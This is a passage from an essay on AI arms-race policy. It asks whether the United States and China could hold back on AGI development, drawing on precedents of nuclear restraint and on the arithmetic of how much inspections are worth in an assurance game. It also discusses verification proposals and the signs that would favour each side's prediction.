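The Soviet programme did less damage to the United States than a secret AGI programme might. Washington could survive being deceived for 20 years because it could still deter Moscow with nuclear weapons. If AGI were controllable and gave its owner a decisive advantage, the deceived country might be unable to recover.

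### Cases in which restraint held

Attempts to limit nuclear testing have both failed and succeeded. In 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing without signing a treaty. The pause lasted nearly three years, until the Soviet Union resumed with a series of tests it had plainly prepared in advance. In 1963 the three countries banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each could check for from a distance, and none of them has conducted such a test since. They left out underground tests because they couldn't agree on inspections.

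Rivals have also matched each other's restraint without inspections. In September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw nearly all its short-range nuclear weapons from overseas and from its ships, and he invited Moscow to do the same. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar cuts eight days later, and the two countries took thousands of warheads out of service. American officials later complained that Russia hadn't completed its cuts, but most of the withdrawal took place.

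This is the best precedent for restraint in return for restraint, and one reason it worked supports Tegmark's argument. A coup had nearly overthrown Gorbachev that August, the Soviet Union was falling apart, and both governments feared that Moscow would lose control of its own warheads. Bush's offer helped Gorbachev do something already in his interest. But each side also kept thousands of larger weapons, so cheating by one could not have ruined the other.

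China has restrained its own scientists when their work embarrassed or alarmed the government. After the biophysicist He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had helped create the first gene-edited babies, a Chinese court sent him to prison for three years, and the government tightened its rules without waiting for promises from other countries. But nobody expected gene-edited babies to produce a military advantage within a few years.

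In these cases, restraint lasted when governments had their own reasons for it or could see what the other side was doing, and when they could have survived being cheated. Governments would have their own reasons to hold back on AGI only if their leaders came to fear it. Their ability to see what the other side was doing would depend mostly on inspections, and their ability to survive cheating would depend mostly on how quickly a lead becomes decisive.

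### What inspections could add

Inspections help most in an assurance game, where doubt about the other side is the only obstacle to restraint. In a prisoner's dilemma, they help only if someone will punish cheating. A state that should hold back regardless of what its rival does doesn't need inspections.

To see the size of the benefit, take the harder of the assurance games described earlier, in which a state should hold back only if it is about 82 per cent sure that its rival will. Suppose it starts out 50 per cent sure, and that inspectors would catch a cheat 80 per cent of the time and never accuse an honest state. If they find nothing, the chance that the rival is honest is

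0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 83 per cent

which is just enough. Inspectors who caught only 70 per cent of cheats would raise it to 77 per cent, and the state should still race. Moderately good inspections can therefore make the difference between a race and an agreement, while slightly worse ones achieve nothing. A state that began with less trust would need better inspections.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, have drafted an agreement of this kind. The United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the scale of AI training and bans dangerous research, but lets people keep using today's safe applications. Because the parties wouldn't trust each other, much of the proposal is about verification.

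The Institute for Progress reported in August 2026 that most of the promising verification technologies had no working prototypes. It wants American research agencies to fund them, just as an earlier programme, Project Vela, developed ways to monitor compliance with the 1963 nuclear test ban. Until the technologies work, intelligence agencies would have to look for undeclared data centres using satellites, spies and records of chip sales. The institute also wants the American and Chinese governments to use their new dialogue to prepare verification measures together.

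A Chinese scholar quoted in Fudan University's *AI risks come to fore amid standoff with Anthropic* doubts that traditional arms control suits military AI, because it is hard to count or verify and companies and armies keep their work secret. These problems are serious for software that can run on an ordinary drone, but less so for training the largest models, which for now requires huge data centers. An agreement would be easiest to verify while that remains true.

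### What would favour each prediction

Tegmark's case would be stronger if China restricted its own laboratories before the United States asked it to. Two examples would be a rule on AI systems that improve other AI systems, especially one that covered unreleased models, and an order to halt a profitable project after an accident. Either would show that Chinese leaders feared their own AI as well as America's.

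The American government could test whether China would hold back by proposing that both countries stop automated AI research for a month, with agreed checks on their largest data centres. Even if China cheated, the United States would lose at most a month of its lead. Acceptance would be strong evidence against Bessent's prediction, at least while the checks worked. A refusal would be harder to interpret, because Chinese officials might want a pause but refuse because they believed American inspectors were spies.

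Bessent's prediction would be much more credible if the United States verifiably slowed down for several months and Chinese companies used the time to enlarge their training runs. The discovery of a hidden data centre after China had signed an agreement would be even stronger evidence, since China would have secretly broken its commitment as the Soviet Union did with biological weapons. The American pauses of 2026 were too short to test this, and nobody had asked China to match them.

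An American slowdown would leave Chinese companies with less to copy, and the resulting slower growth in their models' test scores could be mistaken for restraint. The number of chips they were using to train new models would better show whether they had chosen to slow down.
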